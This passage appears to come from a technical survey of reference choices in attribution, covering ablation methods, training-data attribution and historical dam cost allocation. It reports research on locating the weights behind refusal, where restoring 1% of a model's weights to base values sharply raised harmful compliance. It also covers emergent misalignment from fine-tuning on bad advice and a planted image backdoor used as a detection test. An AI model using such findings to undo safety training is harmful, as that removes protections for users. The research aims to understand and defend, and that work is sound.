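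Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared three types of ablation in a larger model. They were testing whether language models use separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, as human brains largely do. For each of 46 tasks, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons, then ablated those neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. They ran their main experiments on six models with counterfactual ablation, and repeated them on Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation.

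The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in different domains:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 and 0.4 | 6.2 and 0.6 | 8.5 and 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 and 2.7 | 8.0 and 0.6 | 6.2 and 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 and 3.6 | 1.8 and 0.6 | 3.7 and 0.6 |
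| Social reasoning | 5.6 and 1.5 | 1.9 and 0.6 | 1.5 and 0.6 |

Within a domain, effects were about three to eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under mean ablation. Han and colleagues expected this, because a counterfactual activation pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer instead of just withholding information. In the worked example, the counterfactual changed the output twice as much as the average did. Accuracy can exaggerate such a difference. If the right answer leads by 0.8, a change of 0.5 leaves the model correct, but a change of 1.0 makes it wrong.

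The domain with the largest within-domain effect also changed, from formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation to language under zeroing. Han and colleagues describe the language neurons as the most selective across the six models, but this secondary finding was less stable than the main one. In Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual ablation of the language neurons did 49 times as much damage within the domain as outside it. Under mean ablation the ratio was 10.3, below the 13.3 for formal reasoning.

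The main conclusion held, since ablation always did more damage within a domain than outside it. But the experiment probably favored counterfactual ablation in the comparison of effect sizes. Attribution patching selects neurons by their estimated counterfactual effect, so the selection and the test used the same reference. Deletion tests on images similarly favored references that matched the one used in the test.

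### Comparing attribution methods and circuits

A benchmark for component attribution has to choose a replacement as well. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared methods by how well each one's top-ranked components preserve the model's answer when every other component takes its activation from a paired input. For a circuit containing the top $k$ components, the score is

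$$\text{Faithfulness}(k) = \frac{D(k) - D(0)}{D(\text{all}) - D(0)}$$

where $D$ is how strongly the model favors the original answer over the paired input's answer. $D(0)$ is the result with every component replaced, so the reference helps set the scale on which the benchmark measures all the circuits. A score can exceed 1 if the components left out were working against the answer.

The paper's own method learns the ranking through training. At each step, it picks a random $k$, mostly replaces the components outside the current top $k$, and adjusts the ranking to better preserve the original answer. On a second measure, which rewards small circuits, this method scored 0.49 to 0.52 on four arithmetic tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.47 to 0.52. A method that uses only the gradient at the original input scored 0.02 on all four tasks, no better than a random ranking.

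All of these methods used the same pairs of inputs, so the differences came from how each method assigns credit. A single gradient can be close to zero at the original activation even when replacing the whole activation would change the answer. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by using gradients from multiple points.

The methods might rank differently under zeroing. The first factor in the attribution-patching formula would be the component's whole activation, negated, instead of the difference between two runs. Components with large constant outputs could then rank highest, and a method's score would depend on how well it estimated the effect of removing those constants.

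A different circuit isn't necessarily evidence of a different mechanism, though. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common and rare words in the same copying task and running each extraction three times. The circuits differed even between repeated extractions, but they worked about equally well on all the words. In every model except the smallest, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An analyst who gets a new circuit after switching ablations should therefore first check how much the circuit varies when the extraction is repeated with the same ablation.

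### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all the replacement values on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

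Let $m$ be the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the actual one. A replacement value $v$ then corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the actual activation and the partner's, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's. In the worked example, the actual activation is 5.5 and the partner's is 4.5, so the midpoint $m$ is 5 and the difference $\Delta$ (the partner's minus the actual) is −1. Mean ablation is then a dose of 0, counterfactual ablation is a dose of −1, and zeroing is a dose of −10.

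Suppose a higher activation in this example favors the answer "true". Zeroing then sends later layers a much stronger signal for "false" than the real false statement does. When the model reads the false statement, zeroing lowers the activation from +10 to 0, pushing it further toward "false", the direction it already leaned. The analyst could see accuracy collapse on true statements and stay intact on false ones, and might wrongly conclude that the component matters only for recognizing true statements.

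Mean ablation with a balanced reference set is neutral on average, but not for every pair. The formula for the dose divides by the difference between the two activations, so pairs with a small difference receive a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues observed doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on the draw, so it can leave the activation almost unchanged or swap it completely.

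They next measured how units in later layers respond as the dose changes. At each dose, they replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. This fall is the unit's contribution. Within the natural range of doses, from −1 to 1, it followed a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

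The first term is the part of unit $r$'s contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

If this relationship holds, each unit's response to an ablation is its slope multiplied by the change in dose, which is the same for all units for a given pair of statements. Switching to another ablation therefore changes the size of the responses predictably, but not which units respond most. It can also change whether a unit appears to support or oppose the right answer. In Gemma 2 9B, one unit's contribution went from −2.1 in the normal run, where it opposed the right answer, to +3.9 over the range of doses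 tested, so a strong enough intervention made it support the right answer.

The extra doses lay between the ones used to fit the lines, so the test shows that the response is smooth but can't rule out a gentle curve. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the formula no longer applies. The experiment also covered only one task with a one-word answer, and it tested units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

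### Compensation by other components

When researchers ablate an important component, other components often change in ways that preserve part of the behavior. This is called self-repair, and it can make the ablated component look less important than it is. Early studies found it by looking for components whose contributions rose after an ablation, which suggested that some components act as backups.

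Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation already happens in the intact model. Suppose one component adds 10 to the output, and a later component always subtracts 40% of the first one's contribution. The normal output is 6. If the analyst zeroes the first component, the second one's contribution rises from −4 to 0, and the output falls by 6 instead of 10. The second component is following the same rule as before, though an observer might say that it repaired 4 of the damage.

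Of the 68 units with reliable slopes, 52 opposed the core's signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. The straight lines support this account, because the response of a backup that switched on after damage would stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. The weights also give some support. Ahmad and colleagues used them, without running the model, to measure how closely the signal each unit reads matches the signal the core writes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of the units' responses.

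Ahmad and colleagues also tested a competing explanation. Many networks rescale their combined signal before producing an answer, so removing a large component amplifies what is left. Earlier researchers attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling, but it accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out real backups, meaning components that are normally inactive and switch on only after an ablation. They also tested GPT-2 Small on a well-known task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

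To find backups, an analyst has to change the state of the other components as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in the same GPT-2 task by how much each matters once the main heads are removed, and compares this ranking with one from ablating each head alone. The score is the chance that a known backup ranks above a head that isn't one, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

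| Replacement value | Score when ablating each head alone |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 |
| Mean | 0.753 |
| Resample | 0.691 |
| Random noise with the same average and spread | 0.699 |

The conditional ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements. The choice of replacement therefore noticeably affected the weaker method but barely affected the stronger one. Removing the main heads first mattered much more than the replacement value, which makes sense because a redundant head has little effect while the head it duplicates still works.

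### Activations that the network never produces

Deletion tests can mislead because they create images unlike any in the training data. The same objection applies to ablation, since it can put a network into a state it would never otherwise enter. Han and colleagues raise this concern about both zero and mean ablation.

A neuron's average activation can be less typical than zero. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the rest. Its average of 5 never occurs, so a later neuron that responds only to values between 4 and 6 would activate for the first time during mean ablation. Zero is an ordinary value for the first neuron. Optimal ablation chooses a constant that gives low loss, so it would avoid 5 if that value harmed the model, but the method doesn't require the constant to occur naturally.

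Borrowing an activation from a real run guarantees that the component's own value is realistic. The combination of activations may still be one that never occurs in a normal run, since one component's activation comes from one prompt and the others come from another. Baseline Shapley creates the same kind of mixture by combining features from two inputs. Using closely matched prompts reduces the problem, because most activations are then similar in both runs.

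Researchers can also measure how unusual a replacement is. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation of two important heads in GPT-2 Small was almost exactly neutral for the typical pair of prompts. But it fell outside the natural range in 40% of pairs for one head and 8% for the other. An analyst could report these percentages or exclude the pairs that fall outside the range.

Another reply is to compare the harm from ablating the circuit with the harm from ablating a random set of components. If unusual activation values alone broke the network, the random set should do as much harm. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, most circuits did considerably more harm than random sets with the same number and type of components. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because the random components might have smaller average activations, so zeroing would change them less.

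The experiments on Qwen2.5-32B offer a different control. Zeroing the neurons for one domain reduced performance on the other domains by no more than 0.7 percentage points, so it did not damage the whole network. It may still have had artificial effects within that domain. The control could miss these because neurons that are inactive in other domains are already near zero there, so zeroing them would change little.

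Sometimes the analyst wants to know how the model behaves in the unusual state that zeroing creates. An engineer who plans to shrink a model by deleting heads, for example, will also remove their constant contributions, so zeroing is the right test. *Thinking Sparks!* accordingly treats a large effect from zeroing only as evidence that the model depends on the head "under complete removal", not as a measure of what the head computes.

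For changes made by fine-tuning, each weight's value before fine-tuning is a more natural reference than zero or an average. Arora and colleagues used this reference to locate the weights that make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests. They restored 1% of its weights, chosen by a learned ranking, to their values in the base model. The model's score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on a math test fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. The small drop in math suggests that mixing old and new weights had not simply broken the model. A gradient-based method that restored the same share of weights raised the harmful-compliance score to only 59.5. It also lowered the model's instruction-following score from 74.7 to 47.5, compared with 71.7 for the learned ranking.

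## Experiments that vary the reference for training-data attribution

Suppose a training set contains two identical documents, and either one is enough to teach a model a harmful behavior. Let the output be 1 if the model has learned the behavior and 0 if it hasn't. Removing one document from the full set doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives each document a score of 0. Adding one to an empty dataset raises the output from 0 to 1, so each has a stand-alone effect of 1. The Shapley value averages each document's effect over the two orders in which they can be added, which gives each a score of 1/2.

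An engineer deciding what to delete needs to know how removing data from the full set would change the output. Leave-one-out correctly gives each of the two documents a score of 0, since deleting only one changes nothing. But deleting both lowers the output by 1, even though their scores add up to 0. The engineer should therefore test removing groups of documents. Stand-alone effects can help find these groups, because they are nonzero for both documents.

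Leave-one-out is a poor guide to responsibility. If two suppliers had each sold the developer one of the documents, it would assign no responsibility to either. The Shapley value is suitable for dividing a fixed penalty between them because the shares add up to 1. The stand-alone effect is suitable for assessing whether each supplier's document could have caused the harm by itself.

Data Banzhaf, which Zhang and colleagues list alongside Data Shapley, also averages an example's effect over smaller datasets. It gives every possible smaller dataset the same weight, whereas Data Shapley gives every dataset size the same total weight. Most subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, so Data Banzhaf mainly measures what an example adds to half the data. The two methods diverge as the number of copies grows:

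| Credit to each copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added to an empty dataset | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data Shapley | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Data Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/512 |

A copy matters only when no other copy is present. With ten copies, this happens in only one of the 512 combinations of the other nine. The ten Banzhaf scores add up to only about 0.02, so they are unsuitable for dividing a penalty.

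Responsibility also depends on whether the parts are documents or their owners. If one supplier sold nine of the ten copies and another sold one, Data Shapley gives the first supplier's documents 0.9 in total. Treating each supplier as a single part gives them one half each, because either supplier's data would have been enough. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (Si and Pei, 2024) uses owners as the parts. To explain why one owner ranks above another, Si and Pei look for the smallest set of entries that would reverse the ranking if transferred between the two owners. The combined dataset stays the same, so this compares two divisions of ownership instead of two trained models.

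### Why influence functions differ from retraining

Retraining a model for every example is usually too expensive. Influence functions instead estimate how a behavior $\phi$ would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_m(\theta)$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight on example $m$, $\ell_m$ is the model's loss on it, $\theta$ is the set of trained parameters, and $H$ is a matrix describing the curvature of the total training loss around those parameters. Read from right to left, the formula takes the example's effect on the parameters, adjusts it for that curvature, and converts the resulting shift into a change in behavior. To estimate the effect of deleting the example, an analyst extends this slope until the example's weight reaches zero. The estimate uses only the effect of very small changes from the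 full dataset.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain why influence-function estimates match the results of retraining in logistic regression but often fail to in neural networks. Retraining starts from the initial parameters and may reach a different solution, whereas an influence function starts from the trained network. The calculation usually includes a damping term, which in effect keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training without an example mixes the effect of removing it with the effect of training longer.

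According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions approximate the solution to a more restricted problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\bigl(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\bigr)\;-\;\epsilon\,\ell(\theta,z)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes predictions that differ from those of the trained model, whose parameters are $\theta^s$. The second rewards a higher loss on the example $z$, with $\epsilon = 1/N$ for a deletion from a dataset of $N$ examples. The third penalizes movement away from the trained parameters. The solution is a model that fits $z$ less well but otherwise differs as little as possible from the trained model.

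They tested this on five networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, deleting 20 random examples from each, one at a time. The influence estimates' rank correlation with retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, close to chance, while their correlation with the restricted problem was between 0.52 and 0.99. Twenty deletions is a small sample, but the gap is large. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions (2023)* adopted the same interpretation for much larger models.

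The restricted problem may be good enough for finding mislabeled examples, as Bae and colleagues argue, but a developer who plans to train a new model on filtered data needs to know what retraining would do.

### How well recent methods predict retraining

Newer methods follow the training run itself. TracIn, an early one, adds up how much each training step on an example would have lowered the loss on a test case. Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that such methods can give duplicates different scores. If the model learns the harmful behavior from the first copy it trains on, it learns little from the second, which therefore gets little credit. These scores describe the run accurately, but they would be an odd basis for penalizing suppliers, since the order of the documents was probably random.

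*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through every training step. It also fixes the initial parameters and the data order, so the reference is the same run with some examples missing. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a narrower reference, where one example is missing from one update. If training passes over the data several times, the example still appears in the other passes. They found that many methods assume a simpler optimizer than the one developers use. Correcting this raised the correlation with retraining by 74% to 102% for two language models.

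Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on small language models that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. They compared attribution over a whole run with attribution over 100 steps from a saved checkpoint. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results in all three studies, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Training covered by the attribution | What the test removed | Rank correlation |
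|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, full run | Random 1% of examples | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuning | Random 1% of examples | 0.97 |
| GPT-2, further training | One example from one update | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | One example from one update | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| 86-million-parameter model, full run | Random blocks of text | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| 152-million-parameter model, 100 steps | Random blocks of text | 0.86 to 0.99 |

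The ranges for Llama and GPT-2 come from using different learning rates, and lower rates gave better predictions. Small errors at each step also accumulate over long runs. In the 86-million-parameter model, the quantity that MAGIC carries backward through training grew by at least 0.4% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of about 10<sup>53</sup>, which is too large for the usual number format, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. The correlations in the table come from a rerun that capped this growth. The scores were then finite but still not useful.

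High scores on random 1% removals are also weak evidence that a method handles duplicates correctly. If 1% of a large dataset is removed at random, the chance of losing both copies of a given document is only 0.01%, so a method that wrongly predicts no effect from removing both would almost never lose points. At 20% the chance is 4%, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions get worse as they remove more data. They attribute this to MAGIC extrapolating in a straight line from the full dataset.

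### Integrated Influence

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, apply the idea behind Integrated Gradients to training data. Their reference dataset keeps every input and changes the labels. To choose the new labels for a given test case, they partly retrain the model to do badly on that case while still fitting the training data:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta\ -L_{\text{test}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

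The predictions of this "unlearned" model become the reference labels. For a test image of a 4 that looks like a 9, the reference labels of similar training images might stay close to the original labels but give a somewhat lower probability to 4. Yang and colleagues decided against giving every example the same label or shuffling the labels, because either would put the reference far from the actual data and increase the approximation error.

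They connect the two datasets with a straight line. If example $i$ has the label $y_i$ in the actual data and $\bar y_i$ in the reference, its label along the way is

$$\rho_i(t) = t\,y_i + (1-t)\,\bar y_i$$

The example's attribution adds up the effect of its changing label on the test loss:

$$I_i = -\int_0^1 G(t)\,H(t)^{-1}J_i(t)\,\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}\,dt$$

$J_i$ measures how a change in the label changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters, $H^{-1}$ turns that into a shift in the trained parameters, and $G$ converts the shift into a change in test loss. In the exact version, the attributions add up to the difference in test loss between the two trained models, so the method satisfies completeness. In practice, the method starts from the actual dataset and moves toward the reference in a few steps, training the model for only one pass over the data at each step.

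The framework also shows that influence functions use an implicit reference. For squared error, an influence function is equivalent to a single step from a dataset whose labels are the trained model's own predictions. An example that the model fits perfectly already matches this reference, so it gets no credit, just as black pixels get no credit when the reference image is black.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear regressions with 100 training examples, on 5,000 handwritten digits, and on finding wrong labels among 1,000 images. They scored the first two tests by rank correlation with the results of retraining on random subsets, and the third by the chance that a mislabeled image ranks above a correctly labeled one.

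| Test | Integrated Influence | Influence function | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, little noise in training data | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.815 |
| Regression, much noise in training data only | 0.768 | 0.423 | 0.405 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.138 |
| Wrong labels, handwritten digits | 0.885 | 0.869 | 0.853 |

The improvement for noisy regressions is large. On digits, the method beat the others, but a correlation of 0.164 is still too weak for choosing which examples to delete. The retraining test removes examples, whereas the method measures the effect of relabeling them, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that the method estimates the effect of relabeling poorly.

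The experiments compare the method with others that use different references and no path, so they can't separate the benefit of the new reference from the benefit of averaging along the path. Yang and colleagues also change the reference with the task. They unlearn the label 4 to find training images that support it, and strengthen the label to find images that oppose it. For wrong labels, they make a separate reference for each training example. This flexibility is useful, but the supporting and opposing scores come from different comparisons, so they can't be added together.

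### Scoring groups of examples

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores groups of training examples directly. It approximates the trained network with a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Information loss is how much a prediction's uncertainty rises when a group is removed from the full dataset. Information gain is how much the uncertainty falls when the group is the only training data.

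Both scores can be worked out for the two duplicates. Suppose each gives a noisy reading of the quantity to be predicted, which has a variance of 1 before training, and the noise has a variance of $\sigma^2$. After $n$ readings, the remaining variance is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n)$, so one copy has

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{loss} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{2+\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

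With a noise variance of 0.01, the gain is 2.31 and the loss is 0.34, because the first copy leaves little for the second to add. With a noise variance of 100, they are 0.00498 and 0.00493, because each copy provides so little information that the second is nearly as useful as the first. Tailor and colleagues prove more generally that, for groups of a fixed size, the two scores converge as the noise grows. They tune the noise level on held-out data, so the agreement between the scores depends partly on this setting.

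The reference mattered when Tailor and colleagues used the scores to choose a small training set. An image classifier trained on the 1% of examples chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random 1% and 23.2% for an influence-function method. Information loss did much worse than information gain, which makes sense because a small training set starts from nothing. The older methods did poorly partly because they picked too many images of some classes, but they stayed below information gain even with balanced classes.

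The choice mattered less for removal. Both scores found groups whose deletion made the retrained model misclassify a test image, and on two image datasets they generally matched or beat the older methods. In a third test, Tailor and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding a small pattern to 1% of the training images and changing their labels. For a typical query, information loss found all 50 relevant images, information gain found 97%, and the influence-function method found 6%. But a search for images with similar internal representations found 98.5%, so this test doesn't establish an advantage for the Bayesian scores.

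Neither score has a sign. A document that teaches a model to refuse a harmful request and one that teaches it to comply could both reduce uncertainty about the model's response. An engineer would need another method to tell which document to delete.

### Deleting data or replacing it

Deleting examples also shortens training and changes the mix of what remains. For example, Lee and colleagues removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks of text in a training set, taking them from one kind of data at a time. Removing web text raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, and the model solved 15 more of the 200 test problems than after a random removal. The web text may have been harmful, or the model may just have benefited from the higher share of arithmetic.

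The reference for each deletion was a model with the same number of randomly chosen blocks deleted, which controls for the amount of training. The reference model solved 148 problems. The model without worked examples solved none, and the model without simple arithmetic facts solved 126. The worked examples shared the test's format, so some of their effect may come from teaching that format.

Replacing the deleted data keeps the dataset the same size, but the replacement has its own effects. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 45% of the time. The rate falls to 40% when a developer deletes some bad advice from the training data, and to 30% when the developer replaces it with good advice. The bad advice accounts for 5 percentage points when the reference is the smaller dataset and 15 when the reference is the dataset with good advice. The second figure is the right one if the developer plans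 to make the replacement.

Repeating some of the remaining examples also keeps training the same length. Paulo and colleagues tried this in their study of bad career advice and got almost the same results as with plain deletion, so their finding that some bad advice contributes more than the rest doesn't depend on whether deleted examples are replaced with repeats.

The reference is also harder to choose when a model's behavior determines its later training data, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning (2026)* points out that removing an early record can change everything the model collects afterward. An analyst has to decide whether to keep the recorded later data in the reference or have the model collect new data.

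### The model before fine-tuning or a harmless fine-tune

For fine-tuning, an analyst can compare the final model with the one that existed before, or with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind. The two comparisons are related:

$$f_{\text{bad}} - f_{\text{before}} = (f_{\text{bad}} - f_{\text{harmless}}) + (f_{\text{harmless}} - f_{\text{before}})$$

The last bracket is the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data. If any fine-tuning makes a chatbot less likely to refuse dangerous requests, using the model from before fine-tuning as the reference would attribute the whole change to the bad data. Using a copy fine-tuned on harmless data instead would isolate the part of the change that comes from the data being bad.

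In the career-advice case, the two references seem likely to give similar totals. Before fine-tuning, the model gave aligned answers to more than 95% of the test questions, and Paulo and colleagues cite earlier research in which harmless versions of the same datasets did not cause comparable misalignment. The two references could still divide the credit differently among examples.

Using an earlier model as the reference also hides what the training before it contributed. Lee and colleagues gave two models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, one after training on code and the other after training on web text. Models without arithmetic training solved none of the 200 test problems. After that training, the model trained on code solved 130 and the model trained on web text solved 26. If the reference is the model just before arithmetic training, all of these successes are credited to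 the arithmetic training and none to the code, even though the model trained on code solved five times as many.

### Tracing unsafe behavior to its sources

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that results from fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. Paulo and colleagues studied it in models fine-tuned on bad advice. Deleting the most influential 20% of the advice made the model only slightly less misaligned, but training the original model on 5% of it, even a random 5%, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Like the duplicate documents, many of the examples can substitute for one another. A developer who saw only the deletion result might wrongly conclude that no small part of the data was dangerous.

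The choice of examples still mattered, since one selection of 5% led to a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another led to only 20%. Paulo and colleagues also built a reference into the behavior they were attributing by sampling ten answers to each question and scoring each answer against that question's average. This directs credit toward examples that make answers harmful, and away from examples that merely taught the model to give advice.

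*Concept Influence (2026)* ranks examples in a dataset that mixes harmful and ordinary data, removes those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrains, so its reference is also the full dataset minus a group of examples. *Follow the Gradient (2026)* instead compares the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of harmful answers. If they match, a small training step on the code would make those answers more likely, but this wouldn't show that the model would be safe without the code.

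*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features (2026)* looks for sources of misalignment in the data used before fine-tuning. It starts from internal features associated with harmful personas, finds web documents that activate them strongly, and tests whether fine-tuning on such documents can cause misalignment. This shows what the documents add to an already trained model. It can't establish what the model would have been like without them, particularly since the original training data was not public and the search used a similar collection of web pages.

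### Variation between training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives different results, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Suppose a document raises the share of runs that produce a harmful model from 40% to 50%. In a single run with the randomness held fixed, removing the document could make a harmful model harmless, change nothing, or make a harmless model harmful. The document's score in that run would be 1, 0 or −1 respectively, but its average score over many runs is 0.1.

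Someone investigating a model already in use needs a score for that model's training run, while someone choosing data for future models needs a score averaged over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom note that accurate single-run predictions can be averaged to get the second score, but the average can't be turned back into a prediction for one run. An average can also hide an effect. Suppose every run produces a moderately harmful model with a document, but without it half the runs produce harmless models and half produce very harmful ones. The average harm may be the same in both cases. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore attributes changes in the whole distribution of results.

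Studies differ widely in how much attribution scores change between training runs. *f-INE (2025)* reports that scores from influence functions and TracIn change considerably when only the order of the data changes. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers and found almost no agreement, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds. Their runs all started from the same pretrained model, and they calculated scores only at the end of training, which probably made the rankings more stable.

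Results for groups of examples are more reliable than results for single examples. In every run that Lee and colleagues compared, worked examples and arithmetic facts were overrepresented among the most influential blocks, both helpful and harmful. Paulo and colleagues retrained 12 times for each filter, so their results don't depend on a single run. *RL-IF (2026)* found that removing one record in reinforcement learning often changed the final behavior very little compared with the variation between runs, so it also tested its scores by removing 4,096 records at a time.

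## How cost accountants and lenders have justified and disclosed their references

The Tennessee Valley Authority reported its cost allocations to the President, Congress and the public, so it had to explain how it had reached them. In 1938 it said it had relied on judgment rather than any one mathematical formula. In a 1942 study of the Authority, quoted by Young, Ransmeier replied that there was "little to recommend the pure judgment method". He likened it to what another professor had called the "trance method" of utility valuation.

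Ransmeier also found that the Authority had used a formula after all and had only rounded off the results. Engineers call it the alternative justifiable expenditure method, and they later refined it into the separable-costs method. Each purpose first pays its direct costs, which are those incurred for that purpose alone. The method then divides the joint costs in proportion to how far each purpose's justifiable cost exceeds its direct costs:

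$$x_i = d_i + \frac{m_i - d_i}{\sum_j (m_j - d_j)}\Bigl(C - \sum_j d_j\Bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the total cost, $d_i$ is the direct cost of purpose $i$, and $m_i$ is the cost of a separate system for that purpose or the purpose's benefit, whichever is smaller.

Rounding made little difference to the Authority's 1945 figures for 16 dams. The formula assigned 30.16% of the joint costs to navigation, 29.53% to flood control and 40.31% to power, and the Authority charged them 30%, 30% and 40%. This shifted about $1.6 million of the $346 million in joint costs to flood control.

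Judgment mattered much more in designing the separate systems, none of which existed. The flood-control system, for example, had nine reservoirs that would stand empty except during floods, and the power system had 12 plants. If the engineers had designed a power system that cost 10% less, power's share of the joint costs would have fallen from 40.3% to 36.4%, or by about $13 million, which is eight times the effect of the rounding.

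The Authority's chief engineer, Theodore Parker, offered a different defense in *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects*. He argued that the final allocations were approximately correct whatever the exact method, because the choice of method has a limited effect on the totals. In the 1945 figures, direct costs were 39% of the total, so moving ten percentage points of the joint costs onto power would raise its share of the total by six points. But a small spread between methods shows only that their results are similar, not that there is a correct figure for them to approximate.

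Outsiders could at least check the allocations. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program* notes that the Authority set out its methods in the first of seven allocation reports, and that the Federal Power Commission later reviewed the allocations independently. The Authority entered most of its dams at cost but Wilson Dam at an estimated value.

### Assumptions behind a Japanese dam

Japan adopted the Authority's formula by law in 1953. Norio Okada, in a chapter of Young's book, explains that the formula tended to favor electricity producers. Planners assumed that power had a low justifiable cost, which gave it a small share of the joint costs even when including power made a dam much more expensive. The problem became acute with the Sameura Dam on the island of Shikoku, which four prefectures wanted for different purposes. After threats of withdrawal, they agreed on a compromise based partly on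 the separable-costs method, which then became standard.

The new formula needed a stand-alone cost, an incremental cost and a benefit for each use of the water. Okada describes what the planners assumed in order to get them:

| What the formula needed | What the planners assumed |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost of each use | A dam for that use alone, usually at the same site, with a cost that depends only on its storage |
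| Benefit of keeping a minimum flow in the river | Equal to the cost of providing it another way |
| Benefits of city water and industrial water | Equal to the cost of one dam for both, split by the average of three ratios |
| Operating costs, which reduce the benefits | Divided in proportion to each use's share of the project's cost |
| Incremental cost of power | Based on extra storage set by a legal formula, although generating power doesn't consume water |

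The assumption about operating costs is circular, because it relies on the shares of the project's cost that the method is supposed to find. The assumption about city and industrial water contradicts another part of the same procedure, which sets the benefit of each water supply equal to its stand-alone cost. If the planners had followed that rule here, industrial users would have paid 1.22 billion yen instead of 1.04 billion, or 17% more, and river management would have paid slightly less. Okada calls the departure an ad hoc manipulation in favor of the water users.

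Some of these figures also came from parties with a stake in the result. Okada points out that a power company is charged less if it reports a lower benefit. A public agency has the opposite incentive, because the government may not fund a project whose benefits fall below its costs.

The Kuzuryu Dam was an exception to the standard method. A power company had already started building it when flood-control planners asked for it to be four meters higher. The planners treated the company's dam as given and charged flood control only for the extra height. The order of events was a reason to choose this reference, whereas nothing in the cost table for the Tennessee calculations favored treating one purpose as already built. A similar argument supports using the model before fine-tuning as a reference, since that model existed first.

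### Thomas's objection

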